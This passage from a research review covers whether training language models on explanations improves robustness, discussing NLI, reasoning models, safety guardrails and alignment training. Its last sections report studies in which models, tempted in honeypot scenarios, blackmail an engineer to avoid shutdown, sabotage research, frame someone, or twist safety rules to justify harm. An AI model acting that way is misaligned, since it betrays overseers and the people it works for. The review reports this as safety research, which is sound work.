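To find the cause of the losses, Zhu and colleagues replaced the explanations in three datasets with 32 to 55 blank tokens, depending on the dataset's average explanation length. Accuracy returned to about the label-only level, so they attribute the losses to the content of the explanations rather than to the longer output or extra computation.

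The result doesn't fully rule out loss dilution. Unlike blank tokens, real explanations keep producing errors for the model to correct, and those corrections can compete with learning the label.

The researchers also read 100 outputs in which the explanation model was wrong and the label-only model was right. In 57, the explanation was illogical, and in another 18 it missed the point. For example, one explanation was that a news item about Sun Microsystems postponing a user conference concerned a company's decisions, and the label was "business" instead of "science and technology". Another 23 explanations only repeated the question. The answer contradicted the explanation in only two cases.

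The training explanations were much better than this. GPT-4o rated only one of 360 as unhelpful, and a human checker overruled that rating. The problem seems to be that the model had to answer after writing its own explanations, which were worse than the ones it was trained on.

Training settings also contributed to the losses in accuracy. On a dataset of question pairs from Quora, explanations lowered accuracy by 9.2 points in the main experiment, but by 4.7 points after the researchers searched for better learning rates and training lengths. Changing the model, the source of the explanations or the wording of the prompts did not remove the losses.

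### Gains on unseen tasks

A study published five months later reached a more favorable conclusion. For *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) collected 34 Chinese datasets covering 11 kinds of language task, such as detecting an author's stance. A commercial language model, Hunyuan-turbo, wrote about 252,500 explanations. The researchers then trained Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in five ways:

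- Label-Only trains on the label alone.
- Reason puts the explanation before the label.
- Explain puts the label before the explanation.
- Mix turns each input into two training examples, one with the label as output and one with the explanation. It averages the loss over all output tokens.
- Align also uses two examples for each input, but puts them in the same batch and computes their losses separately.

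The loss for Align is

L = L(label) + L(explanation)

where each part is an average over its own tokens. The label therefore gets half of the total weight however long the explanation is, while Mix dilutes it. Align's weighting resembles the one that Camburu and colleagues used for e-SNLI.

The first results are for tasks the models had trained on. The table gives the average score on five tasks over three runs. The Reason models wrote an explanation before answering, while the others gave the label immediately.

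| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-Only | 73.4 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Reason | 61.3 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Explain | 68.1 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| Mix | 70.5 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| Align | 77.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |

Only Align beat label-only finetuning at every size, and its advantage was small in the larger models. Mix and Align used the same explanations and kept them out of the label's output, but Align gave the label more weight. For the smallest model, Mix lost 2.9 points and Align gained 3.6. This suggests that explanations can lower ordinary accuracy by diluting the label's loss, although Align also builds its batches differently.

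With a planted cue, the same change could backfire by strengthening the cue, but Shi and colleagues did not test this.

Writing the explanation first lowered scores even after Align training, by 11.5 points for the smallest model, 7.0 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 3.7 for the largest. The researchers examined 400 cases in which the 7-billion-parameter model failed after writing an explanation but succeeded without one. Most errors came from misunderstanding part of the text, not from faulty logic. Explanations tend to cover the whole text, including parts that don't matter for the label, which gives a weak model more chances to misread something.

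For the second set of results, the researchers left one kind of task out of training and tested the models on it, repeating this for four tasks with one run each. Each cell gives the score after Label-Only training, then after Align training. The last column gives the score of a much larger Qwen model that was not trained on the collection.

| Task left out of training | 0.5 billion | 1.8 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion, original |
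|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 28.2 / 39.4 | 63.9 / 68.0 | 80.8 / 81.4 | 80.0 |
| Stance detection | 44.5 / 51.0 | 67.8 / 74.3 | 87.0 / 89.4 | 89.2 |
| Chinese linguistics | 26.9 / 41.1 | 43.5 / 47.1 | 52.4 / 53.2 | 58.2 |
| Reading comprehension with common sense | 43.6 / 44.2 | 56.7 / 59.2 | 72.6 / 73.1 | 84.6 |
| Average gain from explanations | +8.1 | +4.2 | +1.1 | |

Explanations helped on every unseen task at every model size, but the average gain shrank from 8.1 points to 1.1 as the models grew. Shi and colleagues emphasize that the 7-billion-parameter model matched one ten times its size on two tasks. Most of that improvement came from training on other tasks, since the version trained only on labels already beat the larger model on reading comprehension and was within about two points of it on stance detection.

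The unseen tasks were also not entirely new. A model tested on reading comprehension could have trained on reading comprehension with common sense, and vice versa. Align models also trained on more text than label-only models. Without a control that used swapped explanations, it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the content of the explanations.

The disagreement with Zhu and colleagues is smaller than it first appears. Shi and colleagues also found that performance fell on familiar tasks when the explanation came first in both training and testing, as in Zhu and colleagues' work. Their gains came from protecting the label's share of the training loss and leaving out the explanation at test time. They also tested unseen tasks, whereas Zhu and colleagues tested each model on a dataset it had trained on. The Chinese collection also has no math datasets, the kind that produced the largest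 gains for LLaMA-2.

Neither study shows whether explanations reduced reliance on a cue. A model can do better on an unseen task because it follows instructions better or has learned more about the language, even if it still uses every cue it used before.

### Nineteen unfamiliar datasets without a label-only baseline

Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, came closer to measuring reliance on cues because their tests included HANS, the challenge set for word overlap. They trained T5-Large and OLMo-7B to give a label followed by an explanation, using either e-SNLI or e-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with explanations by GPT-3. They tested the models on 19 other datasets covering NLI, fact-checking and errors in automatic summaries.

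The study involved about 700 finetuned models, but none was trained on labels alone. The researchers compared small training sets with full ones, and chosen examples with random ones. They also listed the best published results and the score from always giving the most common label. These comparisons can't show whether explanations helped, because a label-only model with the same training examples might have done just as well.

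The table shows four of the models. The first column of scores is macro F1, which weights each label equally, averaged over all 19 datasets. The second is accuracy on HANS.

| Model and training data | 19 datasets | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Large, all of e-SNLI | 56.3 | 63.7 |
| T5-Large, all of e-FEVER | 56.9 | 54.9 |
| OLMo-7B, 128 e-SNLI examples per label | 55.7 | 59.3 |
| OLMo-7B, 128 e-FEVER examples per label | 63.2 | 68.6 |
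| Always the same label | – | 50.0 |
| Best published result | – | 79.1 |

On HANS, all four models fell well short of the best published result. T5-Large's result is especially hard to interpret because its earlier training included MultiNLI, so it may have learned the word-overlap shortcut before it saw any explanations.

The results are more informative about training data. The two OLMo models trained on the same number of examples, but the one that used e-FEVER scored 7.5 points higher on the new datasets than the one that used e-SNLI. On their own test sets, the e-FEVER model had an F1 of 69.2 and the e-SNLI model had 86.0, so choosing between them by these scores would have meant picking the model that did worse on the new datasets.

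Models with more accurate labels also tended to write better explanations, as rated by another model whose scores agreed moderately with human ratings. In one exception, OLMo, trained on all of e-SNLI, correctly labeled a sentence about the band Guns N' Roses but gave the explanation "Guns is hard to form a hard hard hard hard."

### Explanations in the prompt

Explanations can also go into the prompt, next to a few worked examples, without changing the model's weights. He, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, gave five models eight examples each, with or without explanations. Explanations that GPT-3.5 wrote after seeing a few human ones raised accuracy on HANS for all five models, by 3.6 to 7.6 points. Human explanations lowered it for four of them, perhaps because they led the models to copy the input instead of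 explaining. For GPT-3.5, the model-written explanations added 3.6 points on SNLI, an ordinary test, and 8.4 on seven adversarial NLI datasets, but for a smaller model, Zephyr, the gains were about equal. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, measured only ordinary accuracy, with four newer models and six examples per prompt. Explanations by GPT-4o-mini raised accuracy from 58.7% to 80.1% on detecting sarcasm and from 67.1% to 90.0% on evaluating logical expressions, but lowered it from 72.4% to 70.1% on e-SNLI. In both studies, swapping explanations between examples usually lowered accuracy, and GPT-3.5 did worse with swapped explanations than with none, so the content mattered here too. However, seeing a few examples in a prompt differs from finetuning, where a model sees a skewed pattern hundreds of times and can build it into its weights.

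### Reasoning models and irrelevant information

Current reasoning models write far longer explanations before they answer, often thousands of tokens. *SWEET* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models ignore information irrelevant to the question, using five open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek finetuned four of them on reasoning written by its larger R1 model, so they are a large-scale example of training models to explain before they answer. The fifth is Qwen3-4B.

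The researchers took problems from five math benchmarks and had GPT-5.4-mini add irrelevant conditions that left the answer unchanged. For instance, a problem about the cost of 12 pens might add that three of them are blue. They measured the effect as a relative gap:

gap = (accuracy on original problems − accuracy with irrelevant information) / accuracy on original problems

Average accuracy fell from 65.2% to 53.7%, a drop of 11.4 points, or 17.6% in relative terms. Long reasoning clearly did not teach these models to ignore irrelevant information. The experiment doesn't show whether it made them more or less sensitive to such information, because it included no versions of the same models trained to answer directly.

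SWEET is also the name of a method that reduces the gap by editing a model's weights without further training. It has four steps:

1. Find up to 20 problems that the model solves in their original form but gets wrong with irrelevant information.
2. Compare the model's internal activations on the two versions. One comparison uses the same reasoning text after both versions, and the other uses the reasoning the model writes for each.
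3. From each comparison, compute a direction *d*, which describes how the activations change when the model gets distracted.
4. Choose the parts of the network that push activations in that direction, and remove that push from their output weights.

If *w* is a set of output weights and *d* has length 1, the edit is

w′ = w − (d · w) d

For example, if *d* = (1, 0), weights of (3, 4) become (0, 4). The part no longer adds anything along *d*, but it can still affect the model in other directions. The next table shows accuracy in percent before and after the edit.

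| Model | Original problems | With irrelevant information | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.4 / 78.1 | 66.4 / 75.7 | 11.9% / 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0 / 63.3 | 46.1 / 61.5 | 23.1% / 2.9% |
| Average of all five | 65.2 / 67.2 | 53.7 / 65.5 | 17.6% / 2.5% |

The average gap shrank to 2.5% because accuracy rose on the distracted problems, not because it fell on the original ones. Before the edit, the 32-billion-parameter model had a smaller gap than the 8-billion-parameter one, but they come from different model families, so size may not explain the difference. All five models are much smaller and less capable than the strongest current models, so their gaps are a poor guide to how those models would do.

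Fu and colleagues attribute the errors to models working the irrelevant condition into their solutions and doubting or abandoning sound steps. An edit that used only the first comparison reduced the share of outputs that repeated wording from the irrelevant condition by 77.5%, and the share that reached the 16,384-token limit by about a third. Some of the original errors may therefore have been unfinished answers.

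Shortening the reasoning recovered much of the lost accuracy. Budget forcing, which limits how long a model reasons, cut output length on distracted problems by 46.5% and raised accuracy on them from 53.7% to 62.4%. So more computation before the answer does not in itself protect a model. Another method, Chain-of-Draft, had the smallest gap, 2.4%, but its accuracy was only 52.2% on the original problems and 51.0% on the distracted ones.

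The added conditions don't point to any particular answer, so they are not spurious cues in the sense relevant to explanation finetuning. At most, the models may have learned a more general habit of using every number, since textbook problems rarely include one that isn't needed. A model could therefore ignore stray conditions and still learn a planted cue, or the reverse. SWEET also depends on knowing what the model should ignore, because it starts from pairs of problems that isolate the distraction. To test the original defense on a reasoning model, experimenters would have to finetune the model on data with a planted cue, once with reasoning and once without, and then vary the cue.

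## Explanations in safety classifiers and safety training

Companies often use a second model, a text classifier called a guardrail, to flag harmful text in chatbot requests and replies. Alarming words are an obvious natural cue for a guardrail. Someone who asks how to kill a frozen computer program means no harm, but "kill" is probably more common in harmful requests than in harmless ones. Since 2025, several teams have trained guardrails to explain their verdicts, and some have compared them with versions of the same model that output only a label.

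### How guardrails learn to explain

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to write their reasoning before giving three verdicts: whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply refuses the request. The training had four steps:

1. GPT-4o saw about 127,000 conversations with their correct verdicts and wrote reasoning that led to them.
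2. The model learned to produce the reasoning and then the verdicts.
3. The researchers sampled several outputs for each conversation and kept the conversations on which some outputs were right and others wrong.
4. The model learned to prefer a right output to a wrong one, with more weight on conversations it usually got wrong.

*ThinkGuard* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) puts the verdict before the explanation, so that users who don't need the explanation can stop there. With 15,000 training examples, accuracy was 81.2% with the verdict first and 78.1% with the explanation first.

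ARBITER, the method in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, seems better suited to requests that contain alarming words. The model writes the strongest case that a request is harmless, then the strongest case that it is harmful, and then weighs the two. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, trained a faster version that replaces these three written steps with 32 learned tokens. This version can write out the reasoning on request, but only after it gives the verdict.

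Both versions were trained on each of three datasets and tested on the other two. The average F1 for flagging harmful requests, out of 100, was 76.3 for the faster version and 76.4 for ARBITER. Writing out the reasoning therefore made almost no difference to average performance, although the faster version had learned from ARBITER's written reasoning.

### Comparisons with label-only training

Liu and colleagues report a large gain from explanations. Averaged over the three kinds of verdict, their 8-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 67.5 after label-only finetuning and 83.3 after learning to reason (step 2). But the label-only score is suspiciously low. A label-only model trained on just one of the four source datasets scored 78.9, and adding the other three cut its score on detecting refusals from 87.7 to 56.6. On detecting harmful replies, where the label-only model had no such problem,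 explanations made almost no difference (79.8 and 80.0).

A stronger baseline removed the gain for the smallest model. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the same conversations, three times with the reasoning and three times without. The average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without, whereas Liu and colleagues' label-only model of that size had scored 74.7. Six of the 13 test sets come from the same sources as the training data, so this average is a weak measure of performance on unfamiliar text.

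Na also argues that the model decides before it reasons, because sampling new reasoning for the same input changed the verdict only about 5% of the time. This is weak evidence because new reasoning from the same model will usually support the same verdict, so even a model that always followed its reasoning would seldom change its verdict. A better test would insert reasoning for the opposite verdict.

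Two studies tested matched models on unfamiliar data. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the WildGuardMix dataset, either on labels alone or with reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1 before each label. Wen and colleagues trained Llama Guard 3, an existing guardrail, on the BeaverTails dataset. Each cell gives the F1 score after finetuning on labels alone, then after finetuning with explanations.

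| Test set | Sreedhar and colleagues | Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | Requests 88.5 / 88.2, replies 77.1 / 78.5 | 83.7 / 82.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 72.4 / 79.3 | 75.6 / 75.4 |
| ToxicChat | 71.7 / 72.5 | 56.0 / 63.5 |
| WildGuardMix | Used for training | 73.8 / 78.7 |
| Aegis 2.0, requests | 84.2 / 83.8 | – |
| Aegis 2.0, replies | 81.2 / 77.0 | – |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100.0 / 99.0 | – |
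| JailbreakBench, replies | 86.1 / 85.0 | – |
| XSTest, replies | 87.9 / 93.8 | – |

On familiar data, explanations had small and mixed effects. Wen and colleagues' model lost 1.4 points of F1 on BeaverTails, but its accuracy rose from 79.1% to 81.2%. Explanations helped more on some unfamiliar datasets, which would be consistent with the model relying less on cues specific to its training set. But Sreedhar and colleagues' model improved on three unfamiliar test sets and got worse on four, with an average gain of about one point. The two studies also differ on which datasets benefit, with a large gain on OpenAI Moderation in one and none in the other.

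The gains don't seem to require a written explanation when the model is used. Wen and colleagues' model gives its verdict before its explanation. Sreedhar and colleagues also trained a model on a mixture of examples, half with reasoning and half without, each marked so that the model could learn both modes. When it answered directly, it scored 79.6 on OpenAI Moderation and 92.5 on XSTest, close to the scores of the model that always reasoned. As in the label-first experiments on NLI, the benefit must have come from changes to the weights during training. One-sentence explanations of about 15 tokens gave the same average over the safety tests as explanations of about 300 tokens.

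### Alarming words and false alarms

These scores don't show whether explanations reduce reliance on alarming words. XSTest is designed to catch models that overreact to harmless requests, but Sreedhar and colleagues used it to score replies. They also measured F1, which can rise even when false alarms become more common. Suppose a test has 100 harmful texts and 100 harmless ones. A model that flags 70 of the harmful texts and 20 of the harmless ones has an F1 of 73.7. A model that flags 90 of the harmful texts and 30 of the harmless ones has a higher F1, 81.8, despite raising more false alarms. A direct test would take matched models trained with and without explanations, and compare how often each flags harmless requests with alarming words and similar requests without them.

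Sreedhar and colleagues' test on custom policies comes closer. In CoSA, the guardrail reads a policy that may allow things its training data treated as harmful, such as slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in a film, so a model that reacts to the words alone will do badly. F1 was 81.8 after label-only finetuning and 88.2 with full reasoning. Writing out the full reasoning did matter here, since the mixed model scored only 83.2 when it answered directly and the one-sentence version scored 83.7. Full reasoning helped another model, Gemma 3 4B, less, raising F1 from 81.8 to 83.7.

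Written reasoning can also make a classifier catch fewer harmful texts when false alarms must be kept rare. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) finetuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Liu and colleagues' data and set its threshold so that it flagged at most 1% of harmless texts. The model caught 40.0% of harmful texts when it answered directly but only 13.8% when it reasoned first, although reasoning raised its overall accuracy.

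The reason is that reasoning made the model more certain, including when it was wrong. In one example from a Llama model without this finetuning, the estimated probability that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the model wrote its reasoning. A stricter threshold can't filter out errors that the model makes with near certainty. This experiment compares using a guardrail with and without written reasoning, so it doesn't show how training on explanations affects a model that answers directly.

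### Training Claude on reasons for good behavior

Explanations may also affect how a model acts. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied this by testing Claude Sonnet 4 on honeypots, fictional scenarios that tempt a model to act unethically to reach a goal. In one, a model that is about to be shut down can blackmail an engineer. The main measure was the average rate of misbehavior over three kinds of honeypot: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

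The researchers had Claude generate new honeypots with a similar structure and finetuned the model on about 10,000 responses that resisted the temptation. For a second dataset, they gave Claude extra instructions while it wrote its responses, for example to think carefully about the role of AI and be open about its uncertainty. They deleted these instructions before training and again kept only the responses that resisted. These responses discussed ethics and values more actively, in the text that a user would see.

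| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, good responses | About 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, good responses with ethical deliberation | About 29 million | About 3% |
| The same, larger dataset | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |
| Advice without the final rewrite | – | 19% |

Every response in both honeypot datasets showed the right action, so the difference between 15% and 3% must come from something else in the responses. Ethical reasons are a plausible cause, but the comparison doesn't isolate them. The instructions also told Claude to be transparent and to defer to humans, which could change what it did as well as how it justified it. Even the plain responses contained some reasons; in one, the model declined to sabotage a competitor because that would compromise its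 integrity.

Response length is another possible cause. The results were similar when the researchers cut every dataset to exactly 8,000 transcripts, but the responses could still differ in length. The token totals can't be used to compare response lengths because they also include the scenarios.

In the advice dataset, a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. This is less like the test than a honeypot, where Claude has to act. The advice dataset worked as well as a honeypot dataset 28 times its size. The post's introduction gives the resulting misbehavior rate as zero, but its later figures imply about 1%.

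To make this dataset, Claude wrote a scenario and an answer, then rewrote the answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. Without the rewriting, misbehavior was 19%, so advice on ethical topics was not enough. The content of the answers mattered, though the rewriting could also have changed their length.

Training on honeypots also generalized less well. It lowered misbehavior on honeypots but not in a broader automated assessment, where the model trained on advice had the best overall result.

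### Documents that explain a model's values

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, moved the explanations from the responses into separate training documents. After general pretraining, they trained their models on many generated documents about a model spec (a document that describes how a model should behave) and the reasons behind it. They then finetuned the models on examples of good behavior.

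In their simplest experiment, the finetuning examples had the model state cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. That preference could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things or just a taste in cheese. They first trained one Llama 3.1 8B model on documents that based these preferences on affordability, and another on documents that based them on pro-American values. They then finetuned both models on the same cheese examples. Afterward, the affordability model preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transportation, while the other gave more pro-American answers to political questions.

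The documents therefore determined what the models learned from identical behavior. The cheese examples also contributed, since models trained on the documents without them showed the values less strongly. This comparison can't show whether the documents had to attribute the preferences to a value or only had to mention the two together.

Li and colleagues also tested agents that could take harmful actions to avoid being replaced. They compared finetuning on conversations that included reasoning with the full method, which adds the documents first:

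| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the alignment training | 68% | 54% |
| Finetuning with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then finetuning | 5% | 7% |

The documents added 41 million tokens of training, so this comparison alone doesn't separate the effect of their content from the effect of the extra text. Their advantage also depended on the amount of finetuning data. On Qwen3-32B, finetuning with reasoning caught up with up to 80,000 examples, and both methods brought misbehavior close to zero.

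Another experiment did control for length. It extended a five-rule spec either by explaining the values behind each rule or by adding more detailed rules until the spec was as long as the version with explanations. Every version was trained on the same amount of text. Both extensions reduced misbehavior, so explanations of values were not the only addition that helped.

The explanations did work better than extra rules against one kind of error, in which a model twisted its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5-32B, this error fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules. In Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6% to 0% with explanations and to 2% with extra rules.

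### How far the parallel with spurious cues goes

In safety training, as in the identifiability argument, several rules can fit the same good behavior. A model that resists every training honeypot may have learned not to harm people for the sake of a goal, or it may have learned only to decline in scenes that resemble the training examples. Giving a model reasons can lead it to learn the broader rule. The cheese experiment shows this more cleanly than most work on text classifiers, because the finetuning data was identical and only the reasons differed.

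But a document about a model's values also states the rule that the model should learn. An ordinary explanation in e-SNLI gives a reason for one label, and the model has to infer the general rule. Success with documents about values is therefore weak evidence that explanations of single examples would work too.

The experiments also had no planted cue, so a lower rate of misbehavior doesn't show which feature a model stopped relying on. Kutasov and colleagues did find one feature that resembles a spurious cue. In a sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI was named Claude than when it had another name, although the name has no bearing on whether sabotage is wrong. Measuring this gap after training on plain responses, and again after training on equally long responses with reasons, would come much closer to testing whether explanations reduce reliance on spurious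 cues.
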